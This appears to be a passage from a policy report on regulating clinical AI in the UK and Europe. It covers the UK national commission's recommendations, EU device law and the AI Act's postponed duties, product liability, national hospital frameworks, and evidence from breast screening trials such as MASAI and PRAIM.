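The commission says that it gathered evidence from more than 12,000 people. Most of them probably just answered a survey, since two polls of the public and one of NHS staff account for about 12,200. The Health Foundation, a charity that acted as the commission's research partner, also organised a much deeper exercise. In March and April 2026, 78 members of the public attended workshops in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, where they heard from experts and discussed real uses of AI. (The June report gives the number as 75.)

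According to the MHRA, the participants made accuracy their top priority and considered human oversight critical. They wanted regulation in proportion to risk, supported continuous monitoring, and didn't want AI to give any group worse care. The 78 participants can't represent the whole country, and none of the workshops took place in Scotland or Northern Ireland. But the polls also found that support fell when respondents imagined AI working without human oversight, especially in clinical decisions.

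The public wants human oversight of clinical AI, and keeping a doctor in charge of every decision reassures patients. But it also means that a doctor can always be blamed when something goes wrong, and clinicians worry about liability.

### How the recommendations would work

The commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. The most novel is staged authorisation, which the MHRA compares to the L-plates on a learner driver's car. A manufacturer would first supply a new product to hospitals that could show they were ready to supervise it. The hospitals would use it with extra safeguards and collect evidence, and the MHRA could then grant fuller authorisation. Companies would have a stronger reason to produce good data than they do under NICE's early value assessments, because they would need the data to reach the wider market.

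Staged authorisation may apply to fewer products than its prominence suggests. Most medical devices reach the UK with a European CE mark, and the government plans to accept those marks indefinitely. A company whose product already has a CE mark would presumably have little reason to seek staged authorisation unless the MHRA required it.

Monitoring would continue throughout a product's working life. According to HTN, manufacturers would report on performance more regularly and follow a set process for telling the MHRA that a product's performance was declining. The commission also wants a better Yellow Card scheme. Hospitals would still have to supply much of the information, because they know what happened to the patients.

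The commission wants hospitals and companies to share responsibility and to set out how in their purchase contracts. Each contract would list both sides' risk controls and regulatory commitments. For instance, it might require the company to warn of an update and the hospital to test a sample of scans afterwards. This is meant to keep frontline staff from carrying the whole burden of safety after installation. Patients would keep their right to sue the trust, but the contract could help determine who ultimately pays.

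How well this works will depend on bargaining power. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights complains that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. The committee was writing about AI in general, but its concern applies to a small hospital trust negotiating with a global supplier. National template clauses would probably protect hospitals better than having 124 acute trusts each negotiate their own.

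Health departments would also produce an AI readiness toolbox tailored to particular products. A hospital could use it to assess whether it had the staff, safeguards and oversight to run a tool safely. Hospitals would add their own methods to a shared collection and in return gain access to those of other hospitals. The networks in the chest X-ray programme already did something similar in their weekly meetings. A permanent collection could spare a hospital from working out the hazards of a fracture detector that twenty others have already assessed, if busy hospitals take the time to contribute.

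The public would be able to look up an AI device and see safety information, including reported incidents. This would be modelled on the MHRA's interactive profiles of suspected side effects from medicines. The list would need careful explanation, because a widely used product may have more reports than a dangerous one that few hospitals use.

Finally, the MHRA would gain stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers that break the law. These powers wouldn't affect hospitals that lack a safety case. That is a matter for NHS England and its separate review of DCB0129 and DCB0160.

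On compensation, the commission recommends that the Department of Health and Social Care bring together organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients can obtain redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. This would lead to more discussion but would not set a rule about who pays. The Royal College of Radiologists had wanted a national discussion of several models, including joint liability for manufacturers and hospitals, and sole liability for the manufacturer when AI works autonomously.

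### The responses

Interested bodies welcomed the recommendations, although the MHRA collected most of the published reactions for its own announcement and labelled many of them "supportive quotes". ABHI, which represents medical technology companies, liked the emphasis on proportionate and predictable rules. Haris Shuaib of Newton's Tree, a company that monitors AI in NHS hospitals, said that AI performance can change in routine use and that continuous monitoring was "exactly right". His company would benefit from more monitoring, but it has more experience of it than most.

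HSSIB, England's patient safety investigator, took a similar view. In *Our response to the National Commission recommendations*, it particularly welcomed shared responsibility and argued that no single organisation can manage AI's risks. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, was more cautious. She said the "real test" is whether the NHS has the capacity, skills and systems to introduce and monitor AI on the scale now needed.

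The Health Research Authority had asked the commission to clarify when work with AI counts as research (HRA, 2026). One of the five hospitals that tried to install a fracture detector spent a year on that question and then withdrew. Staged authorisation could make this problem more common, since hospitals would be treating patients and gathering evidence at the same time.

Doctors and hospitals still work under the old arrangements, so the use of AI recorded so far can't be a result of the commission's recommendations.

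### Whether the gaps hold adoption back

Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare agreed that unclear liability was a significant blocker to adoption, according to its *National AI Commission 2nd meeting public minutes*. The Royal College of Radiologists warns that distrust, liability and the work of monitoring "risk slowing down" safe adoption. Both are informed judgements, but neither is based on a count of hospitals or doctors that turned down a tool for these reasons.

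However, the numbers of radiology departments and cancer centres using AI both rose in 2025, before the legal statement appeared or the commission reported. Many physicians also ask a personal chatbot clinical questions, although the law on faulty software is weakest there. Clyde & Co advises them to record why they used the chatbot, what they asked it and why they agreed with the answer, but it seems unlikely that many do.

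These figures show that departments bought AI while their radiologists were worried about it, so it is hard to argue that specialists waited for the framework to make them feel safe. Adoption might have been even faster with clearer rules.

The gaps may matter more after the purchase. A radiologist who expects to be held responsible for a missed tumour has good reason to read the whole scan as carefully as before, and then check the AI's marks as well. That would help explain why so few departments using AI to interpret images report less work, although poor software could have the same effect. In radiotherapy, where mistakes are easier to see, most centres report less work.

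Clearer liability and better monitoring might therefore do little to increase the number of departments with AI, but could let radiologists rely on it more. Both would be essential for software that reports scans without a doctor, because the doctor now answers for most mistakes. The college says such use is not currently permissible or well supported by evidence.

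## European Union rules for clinical AI

EU law already shapes much of the AI that British specialists use, because most medical devices registered in the UK carry the European CE mark. EU law regulates manufacturers in detail but has so far placed few duties on hospitals. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add some, but for most medical software these start in August 2028. Hospitals in the EU have therefore been adopting AI without an EU-wide equivalent of DCB0160, England's safety standard for hospitals.

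### Software classes and notified bodies

The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) has applied across the EU since May 2021. It uses the same four risk classes as British law but is stricter about software. Under its Rule 11, a program that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could lead to surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

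In the EU, as in Britain, devices in Class IIa and above need outside certification. But British law puts software in Class I by default, so a program that suggests treatments could need a notified body's certificate in the EU and only the manufacturer's own declaration in Britain.

The stricter rule does not yet apply to every product. Software that was in Class I under the older European rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 if its manufacturer applied for certification in time and has not significantly changed the design. Some hospitals in the EU may therefore be using AI that no notified body has examined, as some British hospitals are.

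### What the AI Act requires, and when

Under the AI Act, a medical device that uses AI is "high-risk" if the MDR requires a notified body to assess it. A Class IIa fracture detector is therefore high-risk, while a Class I program generally is not.

The manufacturer, which the Act calls the provider, must manage the product's risks, use suitable training data, and design the product so that people can oversee it. It must also document the product's accuracy and monitor it after sale. Many of these requirements overlap with those of the MDR, and the same notified body can check both. The hospital, which the Act calls the deployer, has fewer duties, mainly in Article 26.

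None of these high-risk duties apply yet. In June 2026 the European Parliament voted by 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), took effect on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). It gives delays in writing technical standards and setting up national authorities as the reason for the postponement.

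| Rule | Whom it affects | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| MDR certification | Manufacturers | Since May 2021, with extra time for older products |
| Support for staff's understanding of AI | Manufacturers and hospitals | Since February 2025, weakened in July 2026 |
| New product liability rules | Mainly manufacturers | Products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| High-risk duties for uses that the AI Act lists itself, such as emergency triage | Manufacturers and hospitals | 2 December 2027, postponed from August 2026 |
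| High-risk duties for AI in medical devices | Manufacturers and hospitals | 2 August 2028, postponed from August 2027 |

The main duty under the Act today for hospitals using certified imaging software is thus to support their staff's understanding of AI. This duty is light, because the July amendments require hospitals to "take measures to support" staff's AI literacy but not to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

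Many products will be exempt from the high-risk duties even after August 2028. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. The exemption also covers hospitals that use the product. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, presumably including those in many public hospitals. The exemption gives companies a reason to launch products before the deadline and perhaps to avoid major improvements afterwards.

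### Whether medical devices will stay under the AI Act

The duties due in 2028 may never apply in their present form. Manufacturers wanted a single set of rules for medical AI, but the EU's member governments insisted on keeping the AI Act's requirements alongside the MDR's, according to the industry association MedTech Europe. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects a separate reform of the MDR to settle the overlap (*Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, 2026). Meanwhile, the European Commission has until August 2027 to identify AI Act requirements that it can limit because device law already gives equal protection.

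The Commission proposed the MDR reform in December 2025. Trevino explains in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that it would relax some classification rules and end fixed five-year recertification. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) would also amend the AI Act's list of product laws. The Commission wants to move medical devices to a part of that list where most of the Act does not apply directly. Hospitals using AI devices would then lose most of their future duties under the Act, unless the reformed device law replaced those duties.

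The Parliament's health committee largely kept the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. On the day of the vote, 3 December 2026, the German testing association TÜV-Verband warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, and manufacturers would save money by avoiding them.

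The member governments agreed their own negotiating position on 8 December, which includes simpler rules for AI devices (The Brussels Times, *EU takes major step on medical device rules, shifting recertification focus*, 2026). The full Parliament aimed to vote in early 2027 (Council of the EU, 2026). The UK plans to accept CE marks indefinitely, so British hospitals would probably receive products approved under whatever rules the EU adopts, although the UK no longer has a vote on them.

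### Installing the fracture detector in an EU hospital

HealthVCF is the fracture detector from the five-hospital project in England and Wales. An EU hospital that buys it today should check that its CE mark is valid and that its intended purpose covers the planned use. National law sets many of the detailed rules for operating medical devices.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would probably require a data protection assessment, because the software processes health data on a large scale. If the supplier handles that data for the hospital, the two also need a contract that limits what the supplier can do with it. The hospital must support the AI literacy of the staff who will use the software.

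After installation, the manufacturer has to monitor the product and report serious incidents to the authorities. Under EU device law, member countries must encourage hospitals and patients to report incidents, but each country decides whether to require hospitals to do so.

If the high-risk duties take effect as planned and the product is not exempt, the hospital will also have to:

- use the tool according to its instructions, and give trained staff the authority to oversee it;
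- make sure that the scans it sends are suitable for the tool, as far as it controls them;
- tell the staff concerned and their representatives before using the tool at work;
- monitor how the tool performs, and stop using it and alert the manufacturer and the authorities if it may be dangerous;
- keep the tool's automatic logs for at least six months, if it controls them.

These duties are the closest EU counterpart to DCB0160, but they do not require the hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log or write a safety case. The difference matters for faults that arise from local IT, such as the forwarding rule that sent the detector duplicate scans at one of the five hospitals. Under the AI Act, staff might have to report such a fault once they noticed it, whereas a hospital following DCB0160 should ask before installation how the forwarding could go wrong and how that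 would affect patients.

The English standard is more demanding than the EU's AI Act, but hospitals often fail to follow it. The Act has stronger penalties. A deployer that breaches its duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, although each country decides how far to fine public bodies. A hospital might therefore take a modest EU duty more seriously than a demanding English one, but nobody can test this before 2028.

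The Act also requires a fundamental rights impact assessment, which is closer to a safety case. Before using certain AI systems, public bodies and private organisations that provide public services must describe how they will use the systems, who the systems could harm and how people will supervise them. This requirement could apply to emergency triage software, but not to an ordinary fracture detector. The assessment deals with people's rights more broadly, so it would not replace a detailed analysis of clinical hazards.

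### Technology assessment without a European NICE

No EU body assesses fracture-detection software the way NICE assessed contouring software. The nearest counterpart is the joint clinical assessment under the Health Technology Assessment Regulation, which has applied since January 2025. Experts from national assessment bodies jointly review the clinical evidence for a product, so that each country does not have to repeat that review. The assessments began with certain medicines and were due to extend to selected high-risk devices in 2026.

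Use of AI is one criterion for choosing which devices to assess, but a device can be chosen only if EU expert panels have given an opinion on its clinical evaluation. Those panels mainly examine Class III implants and Class IIb devices that deliver or remove medicines. An AI-controlled insulin pump might therefore qualify, but software that reads scans would not, even if hospitals across Europe used it.

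A joint assessment compares a product's clinical effects with those of existing care. It does not consider cost or recommend use, so it would not settle whether a hospital should buy the product. Each country must take the assessment into account and then reach its own conclusion. Countries can cooperate voluntarily on other technologies, but the EU has no equivalent of NICE's conditional recommendations. A company whose imaging software has a CE mark may still have to persuade national assessors, insurers and individual hospitals separately.

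### Software as a product

The EU has gone further than Britain in settling who can claim for faulty software. Britain's Consumer Protection Act 1987 was based on a 1985 European directive, and both left it unclear whether software sold on its own was a product. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive classes software as a product, whether it runs on a hospital's server or over the internet. Member countries had until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it covers products sold after that date.

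If a faulty update makes a fracture detector stop marking fractures, an injured patient can claim against the manufacturer without proving that it was careless. A manufacturer that still controls the software after the sale, for example through updates, can also be liable for faults that appear later. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, if the claim is likely to be right but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove.

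To win, the patient has to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A missed fracture would not be enough, because if a manufacturer truthfully states that its program detects 90% of fractures, the program will miss one in ten even when it works as designed. The directive also generally does not make the hospital liable, so claims that a radiologist was careless or that a hospital chose an unsuitable tool depend on national law.

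The Commission tried to make such negligence claims easier in September 2022, when it proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts presume, in some cases, that a person's fault caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. European doctors therefore have no common answer on who is responsible when a clinician relies on a wrong result, the question that worries British radiologists. English law is arguably clearer on this since the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement, though the EU has better rules on defective software.

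| Function | UK | EU-wide |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the product | Outside certificate from Class IIa; software in Class I by default; CE marks accepted | Outside certificate from Class IIa; software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least IIa |
| Assessing risk in the hospital | DCB0160, in England | Data protection assessment now; AI Act duties from 2028, without a clinical safety case |
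| Judging benefit and value | NICE evaluations | Joint clinical assessments, which leave out cost and do not reach imaging software |
| Monitoring after installation | Manufacturer; DCB0160 review after changes or incidents | Manufacturer; hospital too from 2028 |
| Compensation for defective software | Standalone software may not count as a product | Standalone software counts as a product |

### The Commission's study of hospitals

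The European Commission's *Study on the deployment of AI in healthcare* (2025) concludes that hospitals are adopting AI slowly even though many products are available. Two consultancies, PwC EU Services and Open Evidence, reviewed the literature and consulted patients, health professionals, hospitals, AI developers and regulatory experts. They also examined case studies on triage, administration, cancer detection and cancer treatment.

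The study sorts the obstacles into four groups. The technical ones include incompatible data, inadequate IT and uncertainty about how well a product works locally. The legal ones include complex regulation, privacy and liability. Hospitals also struggle with financing and with involving the people who will use the tools, while staff may distrust AI, lack digital skills or rely on it too much. Regulation is therefore only part of the problem, as in Britain, where IT and funding also delayed several projects. The list does not show how many hospitals each obstacle stopped.

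The study also describes "accelerators", which are strategies that hospitals around the world have used to overcome these obstacles. Its suggestions for the EU include common data standards, centres of excellence, dedicated funding and a catalogue of AI products. It also suggests that hospitals test products on their own patients, measure whether they bring a real benefit there, and monitor them afterwards. These checks would fill much of the gap between a CE mark and safe use, but hospitals do not have to follow the suggestions.

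The Commission has since launched COMPASS-AI, a programme to develop guidelines for using AI in clinical practice, with a focus on cancer care and remote areas. The programme resembles the practical help that British hospitals in the chest X-ray programme found useful. It came too late to explain the use of AI that European surveys recorded in 2024.

### Whether doctors find the rules helpful

The Standing Committee of European Doctors (CPME), which represents national medical associations, thinks regulation can both help and hinder adoption. In *Deployment of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2024), it recommends certifying AI to increase doctors' trust, and complains that most products on offer lack outside certification. But it also lists hospitals' new duties under the AI Act among the possible reasons for low uptake. Those duties had not started in 2024 and still have not, so only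 the prospect of them could have discouraged hospitals.

CPME's other requests would be familiar to British doctors. It wants clinical guidelines that define good practice, and it wants national authorities to make clear that the organisation adopting an AI system is responsible for its errors, potentially together with the developer. In England, the NHS trust would normally already pay damages for such errors. CPME also wants hospital managers, rather than individual doctors, to carry out fundamental rights assessments. Its paper is a policy statement and does not measure whether doctors use more AI in countries with clearer rules.

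*Requirements and key factors for the successful implementation of AI* (Goerss, Byskov and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence from hospitals. For the CAIDX project, researchers interviewed 55 people, including clinicians, managers, IT staff and developers, in Denmark, Sweden, Germany and Poland between November 2023 and April 2024. They formally analysed only the interviews and group discussions from Rostock, Germany. Researchers at the other sites then compared the results with their own notes, so the findings may reflect German hospitals more than the four-country sample suggests. The researchers also recruited through the project's own networks, which probably attracted people interested in AI.

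Some interviewees seemed to trust certified products without knowing what certification involved. One radiologist had no time to check the tools and assumed that "someone who is responsible" had checked every icon on the desktop. This supports the idea that device approval makes doctors more willing to use AI, even without British guidance. But such confidence can be unsafe. Goerss and colleagues argue that current certification suits AI poorly and leaves users to check quality themselves, while many doctors believe that the hospital or manufacturer has already done so. They call this a dangerous gap in responsibility.

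They do not think more certification rules would close the gap, because developers already find the process too complex and expensive. They want hospitals to define responsibilities, train staff and involve clinicians early, and companies to supply short, standard documents on each product's performance and limits. They consider the AI Act an important step for patient safety, but the interviews took place before it came into force and cannot show whether it helps.

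Interviewees often described delays similar to those in Britain. Introducing a tool commonly took many months and sometimes more than a year, purchasing procedures were hard to follow, and IT systems were incompatible. The Danish and Swedish sites had central innovation teams to handle the administrative and regulatory work for testing AI prototypes. One manager complained that some hospitals cited the GDPR as a reason not to introduce applications that other hospitals were using. The GDPR applied to all of them, so the difference came from how each hospital interpreted it.

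## National frameworks in other European countries

EU law determines which AI products a hospital may buy, but leaves most hospital safety checks, value assessments and funding to each country. The Netherlands, France, Germany and Sweden each have parts of what Britain has, but none has both a national body that routinely issues verdicts on hospital imaging software and a rule that each hospital must write a safety case for it. Their hospitals use AI too. Parts of Sweden, Denmark and Germany have started using AI in breast screening ahead of the UK, whose national screening committee wanted better evidence first.

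### What the WHO survey counted

The World Health Organization (WHO) surveyed its European Region, which reaches from Iceland to Kazakhstan, between June 2024 and March 2025. Adib, Letchford and colleagues (2026), in *Governance of artificial intelligence for health systems, WHO European Region*, report the answers of 50 of the 53 member countries:

| What the country had | Countries |
|---|---|
| Ethical guidelines on AI, either for health or for all sectors | 14 (28%) |
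| Ethical guidelines on AI written for health | 4 (8%) |
| Liability standards for AI, or guidance on applying existing ones | 4 (8%) |
| A government agency that monitors the use of AI in healthcare | 12 (24%) |
| Policies on buying, developing and using AI in health | 13 (26%) |
| A process for people affected by AI to complain | 5 (10%) |
| No policy on AI in health, or unsure whether it had one | 32 (64%) |

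By this measure, a minority of countries have official guidance on clinical AI, which supports the view that the British framework is unusual. But the survey can't show how well each country controls what its hospitals do. Many countries have binding rules on medical devices that cover AI without mentioning it, and a question about AI policies could easily miss them. It could also miss advice from professional bodies such as the British royal colleges. The figure for liability has the same weakness, because courts can apply ordinary negligence law to AI without a special standard, as English courts would.

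The answers also depended on how each country understood the questions. Ten countries said they had developed new health-specific laws on AI, but only four said, in answer to another question, that they had issued legislation to govern AI in health. Adib and colleagues checked answers against documents where they could, and acknowledge that countries may have interpreted the terms differently. The survey also counts Andorra and Germany equally, so the 28% is a share of governments, and most Europeans could live in countries with guidelines even if most countries have none.

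### The Netherlands: a hospital covenant and a guideline on algorithms

Dutch hospitals have a safety duty that resembles DCB0160, England's standard for hospitals, more closely than any EU-wide rule now in force does. Hospital associations first signed a covenant on medical technology in 2011. Under it, a hospital analyses the risks of a new device before introducing it, makes sure its users are competent, and keeps checking the device until it goes out of use. The covenant is a sector agreement, not a law, but the Dutch health inspectorate expects hospitals to follow it. It was written as much for equipment such as infusion pumps as for software, so it contains little about problems particular to AI.

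A guideline commissioned by the Dutch health ministry and published at the end of 2021 covers algorithms that estimate the chance that a patient has a disease or will develop one. It follows an algorithm through six phases: preparing the data, developing the model, validating it, turning it into software, assessing its effect on care, and using it in practice. Hospitals most often lack evidence for the fifth phase, which matters because an accurate prediction helps a patient only if it leads a doctor to do something different. The guideline is voluntary, but hospitals can use it as a list of things to ask a supplier.

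The Netherlands has no equivalent of NICE's recommendation of nine contouring products. Hospitals generally pay for AI from the budgets they negotiate with health insurers, so no national recommendation comes with funding.

Even so, Dutch radiologists took up AI early. Van Leeuwen and colleagues sent a questionnaire to a contact in each of the country's 69 radiology departments every spring from 2020 to 2022. The number of departments reporting certified AI in clinical use rose from 14 to 23. Only 33 departments answered in 2022, so the true share was at least a third and could have been much higher. The UK figure of 69% dates from two years later, when AI was more common everywhere, so it doesn't show that Britain was ahead. The Dutch departments named cost and connecting the software to their IT systems as the main obstacles, much as British hospitals do.

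### France and Germany: money that follows a verdict

France and Germany both have national bodies that assess individual digital products and can require insurers to pay for them. But these arrangements mostly don't cover the software that radiologists and oncologists use.

In France, the Haute Autorité de santé (HAS), the national health authority, assesses medical devices whose makers want public reimbursement. Since 2020 it has asked companies whose devices use machine learning to fill in a 42-item form on matters such as the training data, the model's performance and how the model behaves when the input is poor. A fast-track scheme introduced in 2023 lets the health insurance system pay for a promising digital product for one year while its maker completes the evidence. The scheme covers only remote patient monitoring and digital treatments, so a hospital that wants a fracture detector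 has to fund it another way.

A French bioethics law of 2021 also requires health professionals who use a device based on machine learning to make sure that the patient knows about it and about the resulting interpretation. England has no specific rule of this kind. The French rule protects the patient's right to know, but a hospital could comply with it without assessing how the tool might cause harm. In October 2025, when many doctors elsewhere in Europe were already using chatbots, HAS gave clinicians more practical advice in a short guide to generative AI. It tells them to learn about the tool, check what it produces, assess whether it suits their needs and talk about it with patients and colleagues.

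Germany's scheme is for apps that doctors prescribe to patients. The Federal Institute for Drugs and Medical Devices checks an app's safety, data protection and evidence. If the evidence of benefit is promising but incomplete, the institute can list the app for a trial period, normally a year, during which statutory health insurers must pay for it. If the maker then fails to show a benefit, the institute removes the app from the list. A NICE early value assessment provides neither this income nor a clear penalty for failure. But patients must be the main users of apps in the German scheme, so software that outlines tumours or reads scans can't qualify.

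Under a national ordinance on operating medical devices, German hospitals may use a device only for its intended purpose, and only people with suitable training may operate it. A health facility with more than 20 employees must also appoint a medical device safety officer. This officer mainly handles warnings, incident reports and recalls, whereas an English clinical safety officer is supposed to identify what could go wrong before the hospital starts using the product.

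None of this explains why many German-speaking radiotherapy specialists use AI contouring, because the reimbursement scheme doesn't cover it.

### Sweden and Ireland

Sweden's 21 regions run its health service, so it has less central direction than England's. Under national rules, care providers must ensure that devices are safe and suitable before staff use them and that staff know how to use them, and must manage risks continuously. These rules cover AI devices but do not treat them separately. The regions share a council that makes recommendations on selected medical technologies, often with a health-economic assessment from a national agency, but each region decides what to buy.

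Ireland had even less AI-specific guidance when its physicians began using the technology. The Health Information and Quality Authority, which inspects Irish health services, was still preparing national guidance on AI in health and social care in 2025. More than half of the physicians in EY's survey late that year had already used AI, so the guidance came too late to have caused early chatbot use.

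### Two large studies of AI in breast screening

Breast screening allows a closer comparison, because the countries use AI for the same task and national or regional programmes decide how many people must read each image. In most European programmes two readers, usually radiologists, separately examine each mammogram (a breast X-ray), and a third reader or a group settles disagreements. Fewer than 1% of the images show signs of cancer, so the readers spend nearly all their time on healthy women. AI could find cancers they miss or take over some of their reading.

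The strongest evidence comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI, compared with 5.0 without it, and that their reading workload fell by 44%. The panel says most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It takes this as a sign of real benefit rather than overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have harmed the patient.

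A screening programme is better judged by the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that it misses and that come to light before the next appointment, than by the number of cancers it finds. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a difference of about 11 women in the whole trial.

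The trial tested whether AI was not much worse, meaning an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate was 12% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 35% lower to 18% higher, which was narrowly within the 20% limit. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI did not cause more false alarms.

ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* announces that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is too strong, since the trial could not rule out an increase. What it did show is that radiologists could do far fewer readings without a large rise in missed cancers, and that is the finding most useful to a country short of radiologists.

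The German study, PRAIM, was larger but less rigorous. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covered 461,818 women screened at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists still read every mammogram. The software, made by the Berlin company Vara, labelled more than half of the images as normal. If a radiologist judged an image normal that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" feature displayed a warning and marked the suspicious area.

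The 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI, which makes the comparison difficult. In the raw figures, they found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 6.0 without, but they also called back more women for further tests with AI, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. Radiologists differ in how readily they call women back, and they submitted more of the apparently normal images through the AI viewer. After adjusting for both, Eisemann and colleagues estimated 6.7 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and slightly fewer callbacks with AI. They got similar results from several other analyses, but the adjustment more than doubled the difference in cancer detection and reversed the result for callbacks, so the conclusion depends heavily on the statistical model. Some of the researchers worked for Vara.

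| | MASAI, Sweden | PRAIM, Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided whether to use AI | Random assignment | The radiologist, for each examination |
| Radiologists per mammogram with AI | One for most, two for the riskiest | Two |
| Cancers found per 1,000, with and without AI | 6.4 and 5.0 | 6.7 and 5.7, after adjustment |
| Interval cancers per 1,000, with and without AI | 1.55 and 1.76 | Not reported |

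About 60% of the extra cancers found in PRAIM were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk duct. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance. The German radiation protection office (Bundesamt für Strahlenschutz) notes in *Überprüfung der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung mittels Röntgenmammographie* (2025) that experts disagree about how many of these early lesions are overdiagnosed, though German research suggests that screening increasingly finds the ones that can become invasive. PRAIM is therefore good evidence that AI helps radiologists find more abnormalities, but weaker evidence that it saves lives.

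The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in the AI group on images that the software had labelled normal. A programme that let the software clear such images without a doctor would miss these cancers. The study did not screen anyone this way, but the researchers calculated from a model that such a programme would still find more cancers than ordinary double reading, provided that doctors kept using the safety net on the remaining images.

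### How Denmark, Sweden and Germany responded

Denmark's Capital Region, around Copenhagen, introduced AI into routine breast screening in late 2021 without waiting for a randomised trial, and assigned one reader to low-risk images. Compared with the period before the change, screening found 17% more cancers, produced 32% fewer false alarms and required about a third less reading. Other changes over the same period could have contributed to these improvements.

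In Stockholm, Capio St Göran's Hospital replaced one of its two screening readers with AI in 2023, more than two years before the MASAI trial's results on interval cancers came out. Swedish regions can make such decisions at different times, so a national result doesn't immediately change practice across the country. Gommers and colleagues conclude that programmes may now consider AI-supported screening.

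Germany has taken a middle course. According to Vara's own product listing, Sectra's *Vara AI*, about half of the national screening programme uses the software. If the company's figure is right, Germany routinely uses AI in breast screening on a far larger scale than Britain. This was possible because two doctors still read every image in the PRAIM study's workflow, as the German programme requires, so radiologists could add a certified product without a rule change.

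Removing one of the doctors is much harder. German law bans X-ray screening of healthy people unless an ordinance permits it, and the Federal Office for Radiation Protection (BfS) advises the government on whether the benefits outweigh the radiation risk. The Federal Joint Committee (G-BA) then decides what statutory insurance will cover and on what terms. Since May 2025, the BfS has been able to assess a single question about an existing programme without reviewing the whole programme.

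The G-BA's impartial members, who belong to neither the doctors' nor the insurers' side, don't want changes in how doctors read mammograms to go through that narrower route. In August 2025 they objected that such changes directly affect the balance of benefit and harm (G-BA, 2025). They were responding to a plan to let medical assistants take mammograms under remote supervision. In November they extended the argument to AI. If a preliminary check favours adding automated AI to double reading, they expect a full scientific assessment.

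In September 2026 Vara announced a CE certificate for software that sorts screening mammograms autonomously, which its press release, *Vara erhält weltweit erste CE-Zertifizierung für autonome KI in der Brustkrebsfrüherkennung* (2026), calls the first in the world. The company can sell the software for that purpose, but German screening rules still require units to provide two readers. German clinical guidance is more encouraging than these rules. According to DocCheck's *Was ist besser als zwei Ärzte*, the relevant guideline considers that AI could reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good.

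### Britain waits for its own trial

In the UK, a hospital can buy software to read its chest X-rays, but a breast screening unit can't decide for itself to have fewer people read each mammogram. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in all four nations, and the national programmes decide how screening is done. Researchers at the University of Warwick reviewed the evidence on AI in breast screening for the committee in 2021. Of the 36 systems tested in the larger studies, 34 were less accurate than a single radiologist. APA-Science's *Künstliche Intelligenz bei Brustkrebs-Früherkennung zu ungenau* reports that the reviewers judged the evidence far from good enough to support using AI in screening. The committee did not recommend AI and listed what further research would need to establish.

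The evidence did improve. Scottish researchers found in a prospective screening study that AI increased cancer detection by more than 10%. The University of Glasgow's *Pioneering study finds AI increases cancer detection by more than 10 percent* says the findings address several of the gaps in evidence that the committee identified, but that the benefits and harms need more research. MASAI's interim results were promising but not conclusive. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives detection rates of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it among the first 80,033 women, a difference just short of statistical significance.

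The UK government announced its own trial, EDITH, in early 2025, and the BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that testing would start that April. The trial began in Cambridgeshire in November 2026, about 19 months late, by which time radiologists in Copenhagen had been screening with AI for five years.

EDITH is designed to answer questions that MASAI could not. ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), the trial's registry entry, describes a plan to include 660,000 women at about 30 centres. On each clinic day, a centre will use one of three methods for everyone who attends and has not opted out:

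- two human readers, as now;
- one human reader, with AI in place of the second;
- AI first, then one reader if it considers the risk low and two if it considers the risk high.

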